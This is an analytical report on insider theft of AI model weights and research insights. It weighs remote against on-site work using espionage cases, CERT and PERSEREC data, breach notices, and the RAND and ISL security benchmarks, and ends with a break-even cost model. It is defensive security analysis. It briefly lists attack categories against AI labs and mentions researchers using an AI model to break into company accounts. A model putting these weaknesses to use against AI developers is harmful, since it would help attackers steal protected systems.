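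Working on site did not stop any of these people, and an attendance rule would have changed nothing in the six government cases, where staff already worked on site. The table better supports the controls used in secure facilities. Machines that could not write to removable media would have blocked Manning and seriously hindered Snowden and Schulte. Reliable exit checks might have caught the papers Teixeira and Pho took, and an isolated network would have stopped Ding's uploads. Only Montes's method would have defeated every physical control.

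That reading is generous to secure facilities, since the government sites already had rules against taking secrets home and most failed to enforce them. The failures were mundane, such as a disc writer left enabled or software that nobody had installed. AI companies are younger, grow faster and have less practice with security, so their facilities would probably have at least as many gaps. A company estimating what a sealed room would achieve should base the estimate on how staff will run it in the third year, when the guards know everyone and may check less carefully.

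Three of the six government insiders did not read secrets as part of their main job. Snowden and Teixeira maintained computer systems, and Schulte's theft depended on administrator powers he was no longer supposed to have. These cases fit the earlier argument for restricting administrators before researchers.

Cameras helped in both AI company cases, but they did not provide the first clue in either. Google's footage exposed the borrowed badge after the company had already grown suspicious, and OpenAI installed the decisive camera after it had found the recorder. In the government cases, the breakthrough usually came from outside the site. Three of the leakers gave their material to people who published it, so the agencies learned that something was missing, and a fourth posted documents to an online group that did not keep them private. Montes, whose handlers kept quiet, went 16 years without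 being caught. A state that stole model weights would also have good reason to keep quiet, so an AI company would have to find the theft in its own records.

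## What comparisons between remote and on-site workers can show

All six government insiders worked on site, but so did almost everyone else who could read classified material. INSA says that staff of US intelligence agencies traditionally worked in SCIFs, and some of their work moved elsewhere only because of the pandemic. If nearly everyone with access works in one kind of place, nearly all the leaks will come from there, whether or not it is safe.

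To find out whether location affects theft, researchers have to count the remote and on-site workers who did not steal as well as those who did, and check that both kinds of worker had access to the same secrets.

### Shares and rates

Suppose 10,000 people have access to a set of secrets. Of these, 9,500 work on site and 500 work remotely. Over a year, 20 people leak, and 19 of them work on site.

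| | On site | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 9,500 | 500 |
| Leaks in the year | 19 | 1 |
| Share of all leaks | 95% | 5% |
| Yearly rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| True rates compatible with the count | 0.12% to 0.31% | 0.005% to 1.1% |

On-site workers account for 19 in 20 leaks, but they also make up 19 in 20 of the staff, so on-site and remote workers leak at the same rate. If remote workers were five times as likely to leak as on-site workers, they would account for about five leaks in 24. Someone reading a list of the leakers would still conclude that leaking was mostly an on-site problem.

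The equal rates don't show that the two arrangements are equally safe either, because the remote rate is based on a single leak. The last row of the table gives the range of true rates that fit each count at the usual 95 percent standard. At the top of the remote range, 1.1 percent, 500 remote workers would average five or six leaks a year, but they would have one or none in about one year in 40. At the bottom, 0.005 percent, they would average one leak every 40 years, and the example could cover a year when one happened. Remote work in this example might therefore be more than five times as dangerous as on-site work, or a fortieth as dangerous.

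The example assumes that investigators discover every leak. Suppose instead that they find 60 percent of remote thefts, because the server records each session, but only 30 percent of on-site thefts, because some people carry out paper. If the true rates were equal, remote staff would appear twice as likely to steal. The error could also make remote staff look less likely to steal, since nobody sees a remote worker photograph a screen.

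Employers also give remote and on-site staff different access. In the earlier CISA example, staff may open intellectual property only in the office. An agency that enforced this rule would record no thefts of intellectual property through authorised remote access, but only because remote staff could not open any.

### Where insiders were when they stole

The largest public effort to collect insider cases has been running since 2001 at CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The programme's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The collection therefore leaves out thieves who were never caught and those whose employers let them go quietly.

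In *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011) examined 50 thefts from this collection. Of these, 62 percent took place on site, 22 percent took place through remote access, and 24 percent had an unknown location. The percentages add up to more than 100 because four thefts involved both on-site and remote access, so 27 thefts were wholly on site, seven were wholly remote and 12 were unknown.

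Remote access here refers to how the thief connected, which is weak evidence of where the thief normally worked. An engineer who worked in the office all day and downloaded files from home that evening would count as a remote case.

The figures cannot show which route is riskier, because nobody recorded what share of the work was done remotely. The table uses the 27 wholly on-site thefts and the seven wholly remote ones to show how risky an hour of remote access would have been compared with an hour on site, under four assumptions about that share.

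| Assumed share of working hours spent on remote access | Thefts per remote hour, compared with thefts per on-site hour |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 times as many |
| 10% | 2.3 times as many |
| 20% | About the same |
| 40% | 0.4 times as many |

The thefts all date from 2011 or earlier, when most people did little work from home, so the upper rows are probably closer to the truth. That would make an hour of remote access riskier than an hour in the office. But thieves choose when and where to steal, and some may go home first because nobody is watching there. Without remote access, some of them would have stolen at their desks.

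The same figures give a rough limit on what a closed network could have prevented. If all 12 thefts with an unknown location took place on site, and the four mixed cases would have gone ahead without remote access, blocking remote connections would have interrupted seven of the 50 thefts, or 14 percent. If all 12 were remote and the four mixed cases depended on remote access, it would have interrupted 23, or 46 percent. Both figures assume that no thief would have switched to another method, so the real effect would have been smaller. Email from work and removable media were each used in 30 percent of the thefts, and a closed network would not have blocked removable media.

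Even the low figure is higher than in the earlier invented example, where an on-site-only rule stopped no insiders. The difference would have to come from the network block rather than from attendance.

Hanley and colleagues chose the 50 cases from 64 because the events would probably have left traces that monitoring software could detect. This leaves out people who memorised secrets and probably many who took them on paper. Most of these people would have worked on site, like nearly everyone else at the time, so the sample probably understates the on-site share. The collection also depends on employers going to court. In a survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, organisations handled 72 percent of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. It is unclear which way this biases the figures. Companies may be more willing to prosecute when server logs give them a clear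 record, which would overrepresent remote cases, but documents found in a bag search at the door are also good evidence.

The insiders usually steal at work, during normal hours, and take information they already have permission to use, according to a chapter on CERT's model of these thefts published on the technology-book website InformIT. As noted earlier, monitoring software has trouble detecting such thefts, so many are probably missing from the collection too.

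### Why sabotage looks different

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), an earlier study from the same programme, seems to suggest the opposite. It examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders damaged an employer's systems, data or reputation. The insiders attacked only by remote access in 56 percent of cases, only from the workplace in 35 percent, and both ways in 8 percent.

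Former employees and former contractors made up 59 percent of these attackers, and nearly half of those had been fired. Fired employees could no longer enter the office, so remote access was often their only way in. Only 43 percent of the insiders still had authorised access when they attacked. In 26 percent of cases the insider got in after leaving because the employer had not closed the account, and others used a colleague's password or a secret account they had set up earlier.

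The study gives a company good reason to close people's accounts on the day they leave, and to look for other accounts they may have created. A closed network would add a second barrier if the company forgot to do this. The study provides much less evidence about current researchers who work from home, because so few of the attackers were current researchers working remotely.

Keeney and colleagues also report that 87 percent of the victim organisations allowed employees remote access. This figure does not show whether remote access made an attack more likely, because the study has no sample of similar organisations that were not attacked. If about 87 percent of those organisations also allowed remote access, allowing it made no difference.

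In *Insider Threats*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2005) objected that the researchers could see only attacks that somebody had noticed, and that disrupting a network is far more noticeable than stealing from it. Staff will notice a deleted database by the next morning, but a copied one is still there. The study's picture of who attacks and from where is therefore probably more complete than any picture of theft could be.

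### Americans who spied

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to cover 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. The group includes traditional spies, leakers and people who stole trade secrets for foreign governments.

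The published tables record what the spies handed over and where they delivered it, which may not be where they took it. Among people who began spying after 1990, the most common place was outside the United States, at 31 percent of the locations mentioned. Someone who copied files at a desk in Virginia and delivered them in Vienna would be counted as outside the United States. Herbig grouped downloads from classified networks at work with emails sent from home under "other".

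The record of what the spies handed over is more useful. Among those who began after 1990, original documents or photographs made up 30 percent of the media mentioned in public sources, electronic files 28 percent, memory 14 percent and photocopies 13 percent. Among those who began before 1980, memory made up 5 percent and electronic files 3 percent. Exit checks and sealed ports might have stopped some of the paper and files, but not what the spies remembered.

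These figures count mentions, and one spy may account for several. Herbig warns that much of the data is missing because investigators withhold details that would reveal their methods. Spies who were never caught probably relied on memory more often than those who were, since memorizing leaves no document to find. The figures therefore probably make physical controls look more effective than they are.

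Surveillance and tips together accounted for about three fifths of the known methods of detection in every period, and investigators did not catch most of these people in the act of taking secrets. Surveillance and tips usually depend on someone already having a reason to suspect the person, and neither depends much on whether the person worked at home. In company cases, detection often starts with a log, so those cases are more vulnerable than the spy database to bias from differences in how remote and on-site workers are caught. But nearly everyone in the spy database had worked on site, so it has almost no remote workers to compare them with.

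The database also shows how a change in official policy can look like a change in behaviour. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied the first 150 spies and found that the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s. They attributed part of the increase to the government's decision in the mid-to-late 1970s to prosecute more openly, and to new laws that made trials easier. If remote work had spread in 1980, a researcher who simply compared the decades would have attributed the whole increase to it.

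Late discovery distorts the figures in the other direction. PERSEREC added 36 people to the database between its 2008 report and the 2017 one, and some of them had begun spying many years earlier. Remote work on sensitive material is recent, so a larger share of thefts by remote workers may still be undiscovered. Comparing an old on-site group with a new remote one today would probably make remote work look safer than it is.

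Herbig and Wiskoff also found that about 80 percent of the 150 had shown at least one behaviour that US clearance rules treat as a concern, such as money trouble or heavy drinking. They concluded that such signs cannot predict espionage by themselves, because the signs are common among cleared staff and spies are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 10,000 cleared people are spies, and that four of the five and 20 percent of the honest staff show a sign. A manager who reported everyone with a sign would report 2,003 people, including four spies.

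The signs that managers notice through daily contact would therefore mostly point to honest people. The extra observation is worth having only if the company can investigate many false alarms cheaply and without driving away good staff.

### Before and after the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, many employers sent their staff home at almost the same time. This shift has a major advantage for researchers over ordinary remote work because neither employers nor employees chose it. People who ordinarily work from home differ from those who don't, and that may explain any difference in theft between the two groups.

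*The Shifting Landscape of Cybersecurity* (Ozer, Bastug and colleagues, 2024) uses this change to compare the breach notices that organisations filed with the Montana Department of Justice for the two years before and the two years after 1 April 2020. The number of incidents more than doubled, from 686 to 1,441, and the number of Montana residents affected rose from 242,973 to 403,302. The median breach remained tiny, affecting three people before that date and four after.

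The rise is real, but without a comparison group, such as hospitals or factories whose staff stayed on site, the study cannot show that remote work caused it. Criminals may have attacked more organisations everywhere, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file separate notices. The median length of an incident also fell from nine days to four, which Ozer and colleagues suggest may mean that security staff had become better at spotting breaches. If so, some of the extra incidents are ones that staff would previously have missed. Each of these possibilities would make the effect of remote work look larger than it was.

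Notification laws also cover only the loss of residents' personal information, so the theft of an AI company's model weights or training methods might never appear in a notice. The study doesn't separate insiders from outsiders, and the notices were too vague for Ozer and colleagues to code how each breach happened.

Vendors' figures from the same period are weaker evidence still. *Cybersecurity Challenge Analysis of Work-from-Anywhere (WFA) and Recommendations* (2024) cites a survey in which 53 percent of participants reported more phishing since the pandemic began, and another source that put the rise in phishing emails at 600 percent since the end of February 2020. Attack counts measure how many emails criminals sent, and they sent them to office workers too. The paper also cites data from NETSCOUT, a company that sells network defences, showing over 10 million attempts in 2020 to knock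 services offline by flooding them with traffic, 1.6 million more than in 2019. Most attacks of that kind have little to do with where employees work, so their growth suggests that crime was rising for other reasons.

Surveys are not much better at showing what share of thefts insiders commit, which matters because an on-site-only rule does more against outsiders. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which organisations attributed 20 percent of electronic crimes to known or suspected insiders. Forcepoint, which sells software for monitoring employees, sponsored the survey. The figure covers all electronic crime, including crude attacks that no AI company would worry about, and leaves out insiders nobody suspected, so the insider share of thefts that would matter to an AI company is probably higher.

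### Pilots of remote work on sensitive material

The most relevant comparison would involve people doing secret work from home. According to INSA, pilot projects have let staff do classified work from any location, though so far only up to Secret, the middle of the three main US classification levels. INSA thinks the technology can overcome the remaining hurdles, which include changing security policy and making the systems safe enough for more highly classified material.

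INSA wants more flexible working, and its paper gives no incident counts for the pilots. Even if there were no leaks, that would be weak evidence for a small group. If 500 people worked remotely for a year and none leaked, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent, three times the rate in the example above. Lowering that limit to 0.2 percent would require about 1,500 people working remotely for a year with no leaks.

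Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, ran a telework pilot that covered about 11 percent of its population (Pillai, 2021, *Teleworking Recommendations, Benefits, Risks, and LANL's Telework Pilot*). Managers chose the participants by job and personal profile, and 97 percent came from the operations side. The benefits listed so far include higher productivity, less leave and fewer safety incidents, but no measure of security, which Pillai lists among the general risks of telework.

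Even if the laboratory had counted leaks, the way it chose remote staff would bias the comparison. An operations employee who works from home will usually have less to steal than a weapons scientist who must come in. Pillai's general guidance also recommends at least five years' experience for staff who work mostly off site and ten for those who never need to report in. Choosing trusted people with less sensitive jobs makes remote work look safer than it would be for a whole research staff.

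An inspector general's review of telework can establish whether an agency encrypted its laptops or closed old accounts, but not whether it lost any information. An agency that fails the review may have lost nothing, and passing it doesn't prevent an employee from photographing the screen.

### What a proper study would need

None of these studies compares theft rates between remote and on-site staff who have the same access. An agency or a large company may have made such a comparison privately, but the public evidence described here does not show whether the rates differ.

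The cleanest design would stagger the move to on-site work, as in the restaurant study by Pierce and colleagues, where the order in which restaurants got the monitoring software depended on the installers' schedule. A company that planned to bring its researchers on site could draw lots to decide which teams moved in which month, and compare them with the teams still at home. Everyone would use the same servers with the same limits on copying, and the people who reviewed the logs would not know where each researcher was working.

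Theft is so rare that a comparison needs a great deal of data to detect a difference. In the earlier invented example, an on-site-only rule cut thefts from ten to five a year for every 10,000 people. A study would need about 47,000 person-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size. A company with 1,000 people who have access, half of them in each group, would need 94 years to collect that much data. Pooling data from many companies would help, but rivals would have to share records of their worst security failures.

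A company can get a quicker answer by staging thefts. It could give volunteers a harmless marked file and ask them to get it out, some from home and some from the office, without telling the security team. If half the attempts from home succeeded and 30 percent of those from the office did, about 90 attempts in each place would probably be enough to show the difference. Hired testers could try to take over the accounts of both groups in the same way. These exercises can show whether controls prevent or detect a theft, but not whether they deter one, because the volunteers know they won't be punished.

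Researchers could also start with known thefts and match each thief with four colleagues who had the same access, a similar job and similar length of service. They would then compare the shares of thieves and colleagues who were working remotely just before the theft. If remote work doubled the odds of stealing, and 30 percent of the colleagues worked remotely, around 85 thefts would probably be enough to detect the effect. CERT's collection already contained 83 thefts of intellectual property in 2011 and has grown a great deal since. The hard part would be getting employers to release work records for the colleagues, who had done nothing wrong.

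This design would still include only thieves who were caught. If remote sessions leave better records than on-site ones, it would overstate the danger of working from home. Researchers could check by separating thefts discovered through the employer's own logs from those discovered in other ways, such as through a tip or a rival's similar product. If remote staff were overrepresented only in the first group, better detection would be the likelier explanation.

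## What security standards and AI companies require between home and sealed site

Nobody has published a fair comparison of theft at home and on site, so the people who write security benchmarks rely on expert judgement. In its 2024 report on weights, RAND described what a company would probably need at each of five levels, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did the same for insights in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn companies not to treat their benchmarks as a compliance checklist, and they leave each company to decide which insights deserve which level. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is written as a standard, but it is preliminary. Companies don't have to follow any of these documents.

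### Where staff may work on research ideas

The two lowest levels for insights contain no rule about where staff work. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask the company to enrol phones, tablets and laptops in a central system that enforces encryption and can wipe a lost device remotely. Staff may not send sensitive material by text message or personal email. A researcher who never comes to the office could meet all these conditions.

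ISL3 allows home working but puts tighter conditions on the equipment. Only company-managed devices may connect to systems that hold insights. The benchmark bars personal devices "even when VPN or remote desktop access is technically possible". This rules out the cheap, common arrangement in which an employee opens a remote desktop on the family computer. Such an arrangement would have been vulnerable in the LastPass case, where the attacker's keylogger was on an engineer's home machine.

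The company must also limit or block screenshots, printing and copying to unmanaged programs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply this rule to "remote-access environments" as well as to the devices, so they evidently expect some staff at ISL3 to connect remotely.

Other ISL3 measures are awkward to apply in a home. Staff must lock away notebooks and printouts when not in use, and the company must check whether outsiders could see screens or whiteboards through a window and carry out random checks of workspaces. An employer can supply a lockable drawer and blinds, but it can't inspect a home unannounced. A company that allows home working at ISL3 would have to inspect by video, which shows only what the employee points the camera at, or accept weaker checks at home. Weaker checks matter because ISL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders.

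At ISL4, remote access is possible only from the small set of approved, fixed offices described earlier. The rule does not mention homes, and a home office could in principle meet the physical, connectivity and monitoring requirements. But a "small set" of locations could hardly include the homes of several hundred researchers.

The cost of an approved office is less clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list many measures for buildings that house sensitive insights, including shielding against radio signals, soundproof rooms and windows that mask vibrations. They do not settle whether an office counts as housing insights if its staff only view material stored elsewhere. If it does, each approved office would be close to a secure facility. If it doesn't, a locked suite with managed computers and a monitored connection might be enough.

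At the same level, production systems that run the most sensitive workloads have no connection to the public internet, so staff in an approved office couldn't reach them over an ordinary VPN. They would need a private line installed by the company.

ISL4's rules extend beyond working hours. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, must disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion, and submit publications for review. A security team compares building-entry logs with trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Fully remote employees produce no entry logs, so this monitoring works better on people who come to a controlled site.

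ISL5 bans all remote work that involves access to insights or to systems that can administer them, so administrators as well as researchers must work on site. Staff may discuss insights only in approved areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that staff might have to live on the site or next to it, because they would then have less contact with outsiders, fewer unsupervised meetings and more continuous protection. The benchmark does not firmly require this, although the summary of ISL5 lists living quarters among its measures.

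### Why the top level depends on being there

An example in the same report helps explain why ISL5 differs in kind from the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine Chen, a researcher who chooses training data. Another team has found a cheaper way to train models, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, a researcher from the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because it has no record of a transfer between these two teams. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the system marks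 Chen's copy so that the company can trace a leak.

All these exchanges can take place over a network, so Chen could work from any location the company permits. At ISL5, no network connects the teams, and Chen does not know who works on the other one. Two researchers on that team prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a portable drive to a hand-over point, where someone must be present to receive it. The ban on remote work at this level follows partly from removing the network, and a company that kept its teams connected would gain much less from the same ban.

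### Where staff may work with weights

None of the security levels (SLs) in RAND's 2024 report bans remote work as such. At SL1, the company teaches new staff how to work remotely. SL2 adds a VPN and a physical security key for sensitive work, and "stringent remote work policies" that include a ban on unprotected Wi-Fi.

SL3 controls how staff use the weights more than where they work. Staff may use them through approved programs, through a server that limits its output, or in an isolated room, and only the room requires them to be in a particular place. For the server, RAND gave the example of a quota of one gigabyte of output per researcher per month. At that rate, an attacker who took over one researcher's account, at home or in the office, would need about 87 years to copy the 1.05-terabyte example file and more than five years to copy the 66-gigabyte slice.

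At SL4, weights sit in a protected setup that may be a single machine or a whole data centre. RAND counted the company's own offices as outside this setup, so a researcher at headquarters, like one at home, can send it only simple requests through specialised hardware. No laptop or phone may come near the setup.

For SL4, RAND suggested a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code that guards the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who controls several employees' computers could propose a harmful change and approve it from another account in one night, before other staff have time to notice. The delay also helps against an attacker who controls office computers, but remote work makes the danger worse because it puts employees' computers on home networks that the company cannot monitor.

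SL5 is the first level that requires some staff to work on site. It allows outside connections to the isolated network only for uses critical to production, and everything else happens "locally and in person". Nobody may work with the system alone. RAND expected training and at least part of research to take place inside this network. Models in daily use would run in tamper-proof devices that answer requests but cannot release the weights. Such devices did not exist when the report came out. An employee who only sends questions to such a model would not need to be in the room.

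The two sets of benchmarks compare as follows.

| Level | Weights, in RAND's 2024 report | Insights, in the 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rule on place; training in remote work | No rule on place |
| 2 | Remote access by VPN and security key, never over unprotected Wi-Fi | No rule on place; managed devices |
| 3 | Remote access through a restricted interface; an isolated room is one alternative | Remote access on company devices only, with limits on screen capture |
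| 4 | Simple requests only, from offices as well as homes | Remote access only from a few approved offices |
| 5 | In person on an isolated network, except for production | Secured company premises only, with living quarters a possibility |

The rules diverge most at the fourth level, because a cap on data protects weights but does nothing about what a person sees.

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer protecting its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Its researchers could work at home under ordinary controls and still be unable to copy a model. But they could leak most of what they know, a risk the company would have accepted.

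### The SL5 draft's remote office

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. At that stage, a model's value comes more from internal use than from customers, so the company has the most reason to keep the model on a closed network and the least need to serve it to the public.

The draft allows a San Francisco office on its air-gapped network, but its conditions don't permit remote work. Every facility on the network must meet the full set of SL5 requirements, including the applicable SCIF rules. All equipment on the network, and every place where staff use it, must be inside a "Red Zone", an area approved for protected information. A home or an ordinary open-plan office is a "Black Zone", which has no network path to that information.

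The draft's escort and two-person rules apply in every Red Zone, so a remote office needs more than one trusted researcher in a locked room. It needs enough top-tier staff to cover illness and holidays, guards or alarms with a quick response, and an entrance that admits one person at a time. The company's chief security officer or site security manager can approve the building instead of a government inspector, which should be quicker but means the company judges its own work.

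Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in sequence on the line between the office and the data centre. The devices should come from different suppliers, following a principle from the US National Security Agency, so that if one has a flaw or hidden weakness, the other still protects the data. If the buildings are close together, the company can run the cable through a physically protected channel.

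It is unclear whether this is enough against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance connections, even with several encryption devices in series. They are discussing links between weight enclaves, where people could carry encrypted drives instead. Staff in a distant office do not have that alternative, because they need a live connection to do their work. If these connections cannot be adequately secured, the San Francisco office probably becomes impractical too, and researchers would have to move to the data centre.

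On a strict reading, RAND's phrase "locally and in person" could exclude such an office. Thiergart and colleagues treat both ends of the encrypted line as parts of one network, so someone in San Francisco is inside it. ISL5's ban on remote work would probably permit the office too, since it requires secured company premises but does not say they must all be in one place. Despite their different wording, none of the three documents would let someone at home work on the most sensitive material at the top level.

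The SL5 draft gives people who work on site less freedom than the 2024 RAND report does. The RAND report allows researchers in an isolated room to run any code they like on the weights. The SL5 draft's enclaves rule out interactive coding, even for someone in the same building. Being on site gives that person only access to the network.

### Arrangements short of a full ban

A company that finds these rules too strict for everyone can apply them only to the people whose access is most dangerous. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to make copies of the weights and 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, so an on-site-only rule for these groups would cover at most 70 people. The company should also include those who manage logins, change the monitoring system or approve code that touches the weights, because each of them could make it possible for someone else to reach the weights.

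Emergencies are the hard part of this arrangement. If only people on site can repair a system, the company must staff the site at night. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people on 40-hour weeks. Giving on-call engineers a VPN recreates the exposed accounts that the rule was meant to remove. A company could instead let engineers at home receive alerts, cut off accounts and shut systems down, while allowing only people on site to grant access or move data. An attacker who hijacked a home session could then cause an outage but could not use the session to copy a model.

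A view-only remote desktop covers a much larger group at lower cost, and a company can vary what it shows according to where the employee is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such a system at ISL3, where access for each request depends on the person's role and project, the state of the device and the location. A researcher at home might read documents from their own project but have to go to the office to open another team's. Administrator rights would last only as long as a stated task. An employee could still photograph the screen, but these limits reduce how much one person can photograph at home.

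Regional secure offices come next. They suit a company with clusters of staff in a few cities but do little for someone who lives far from all of them. ISL4's approved office is the lighter version, and the SL5 draft's remote office is the heavier one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL4 to start early on shielding, perimeter alarms and changes to buildings, and say that ISL5's isolated facilities can take years to complete. A company leasing an ordinary office now might therefore choose one it could harden later, with few windows, solid walls and no tenants next door.

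The US government has gone further than any of these in one respect, by letting some staff read classified material at home. Under a National Security Agency programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified, agencies can use commercial equipment to reach classified networks if two independent layers of encryption protect the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to links between buildings. The pilots that INSA described gave access to Secret material but not to anything classified above that level.

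This is some precedent for home access to material that an AI company might place at ISL4, where the benchmark forbids it. The precedent is weaker because staff who read Secret material hold a government clearance, which involves checks that a private employer usually can't carry out. The pilots are also no precedent for SL5, the top of the scale, where RAND asked for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material, which government staff still read in SCIFs.

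### What AI companies have announced

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many developers had probably already adopted the ISL1 and ISL2 measures or would want to. They judged ISL3 to be within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do. The companies' public statements are consistent with a position around the middle of the scale, with measures from several levels.

Attendance rules are the easiest to check, because companies print them in job adverts. In 2025 OpenAI's adverts described hybrid work with three days a week in the office. Anthropic told applicants that it expected staff to be in one of its offices at least a quarter of the time, and more in some jobs. Either company may have changed its rule since. Google began expecting staff in the office three days a week during the period when Ding was copying its files.

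Rules like these do not prevent attacks through employees' homes. An employee who comes in three days a week takes the laptop home for the other two, and any malware it picks up there comes back to the office. The rules are compatible with ISL3 if the company controls the devices. They would satisfy ISL4 only if staff did no work on insights at home.

Security does not appear to be the main reason for them either. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged staff working on the company's Gemini models to come in at least every weekday. He cited productivity and the race with competitors.

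Measures inside the buildings have changed more. According to a Financial Times report from July 2025, OpenAI had moved much of its proprietary technology onto systems kept apart from other networks, and staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain rooms. The company also blocked unapproved internet connections and restricted sensitive projects to staff admitted to them. The isolated systems and biometric doors belong to ISL4. Restricting projects to the people who need them begins at ISL2.

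This press account describes what OpenAI had introduced in some places, but not how thoroughly. The executive conference room where staff found a hidden recorder in September 2026 had no camera, and an unauthorised engineer could allegedly get through its door.

Anthropic has published more about its controls on weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security measures. These included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. All three work the same way at home and in the office, which is consistent with an attendance rule of one day in four. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require its security measures to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, the threats that most justify a secure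 facility.

Some of the companies' security staff have also helped work out what stricter rules would involve. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and former security heads from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, among others. The acknowledgement does not imply that any of them endorses the draft.

The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A hardened office takes more than six months to build and approve, so a company that wants the option would have to build its secure rooms years ahead, while most of its researchers still split the week between an ordinary office and home.

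## Whether the loss of productivity buys enough security

A company that moves from a hybrid week to an on-site-only rule gives up some research output every year in return for a lower chance of theft. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which attacks the rule affects, how likely they are and how much output is lost. Under the rule considered here, everyone with access to weights or insights works in an ordinary office, and the servers refuse connections from anywhere else. The company already has managed laptops, hardware keys and view-only remote desktops.

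### Which attacks the rule affects

RAND's nine categories of attack cover both weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attacking insights within those categories. The table sorts the categories by how the rule would affect each one, and its entries are judgements.

| Category | Methods listed for insights | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on theft of insights |
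|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Narrows slightly | Narrows |
| Using stolen or exposed logins | 3 | Nearly closes for outsiders | Nearly closes for outsiders, if the rule covers chat and code-hosting services |
| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Narrows | Narrows |
| Going round the access controls | 2 | Leaves alone | Narrows, but may lead staff to keep secret copies at home |
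| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Recruiting, deceiving or planting people | 7 | Stops most impostors, leaves the rest alone | Stops most impostors, may worsen the rest |
| Surveillance and access to networks | 9 | Leaves alone | Narrows at home, worsens at the office |
| Physical access to devices | 9 | Leaves alone, or worsens if staff move in beside the servers | Narrows if devices stay in the building |
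| Suppliers | 4 | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

An on-site rule would not fully stop any category of theft, but it would help most against stolen logins. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes how three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival's AI model in July 2026 to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds much of OpenAI's code. In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal Slack channels. Both intrusions would have been much harder if these systems had accepted connections only from the office, though OpenAI would have had to apply the restriction to Slack too, which another firm hosts.

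The closed network also helps against flaws in the login system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of a single undisclosed software flaw at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An attacker who buys one can use it directly on a server exposed to the internet, but must first get access inside the office if the server is on the closed network.

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked attacks on people as the most important. Bribery, extortion, seduction and casual questioning at a conference also work on employees who come into the office. Remote work does make impersonation easier, because an employee at home cannot lean over and ask a colleague whether they really sent a strange email.

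AI tools can expose secrets to employees in the office as easily as to those at home. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase, for example, may show a researcher code from projects they have no permission to open. According to a court filing in the case of the alleged OpenAI recorder, the accused engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

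Besides exposed logins and social engineering, the experts rated badly configured systems, compromised software suppliers and leaks by former employees as feasible even for amateurs. An on-site-only rule would do nothing about suppliers or bad configuration, and any resignations it caused would add to the number of former employees who could leak secrets.

### A break-even test

The rule pays for itself if

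(p × f × e − g) × L > C

The symbols have these meanings, and every value in the table is invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Yearly chance that someone steals the weights or the most valuable insights | 5 percent |
| f | Share of that chance that runs through remote work | 20 percent |
| e | Share of the remote-work thefts that the rule stops | 75 percent |
| g | Yearly chance of theft that the rule adds | 0.25 percent |
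| C | Yearly cost of the rule | $200 million |
| L | Loss from one theft | To be found |

Here p is the chance for the whole company, not for one person as in the earlier examples. The cost assumes 2,000 staff who each do work worth $1 million a year, and a rule that reduces their output by a tenth.

Multiplying p, f and e gives 0.75 percent, the yearly chance of theft that the rule removes. The rule also adds a 0.25 percent chance, so the net fall is 0.5 percentage points, or one theft prevented every 200 years on average. Dividing the rule's yearly cost of $200 million by 0.5 percent gives a break-even loss of $40 billion. If a theft would cost less than that, the company should keep its remote staff.

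If remote work accounts for 5 percent of the risk instead of 20, the rule removes about 0.19 percent and still adds 0.25, so theft becomes more likely. In that case, no loss from theft is large enough to justify the rule, and a larger loss makes it a worse idea. With the other values unchanged, the rule reduces theft only if f, remote work's share of the risk, is above about 6.7 percent.

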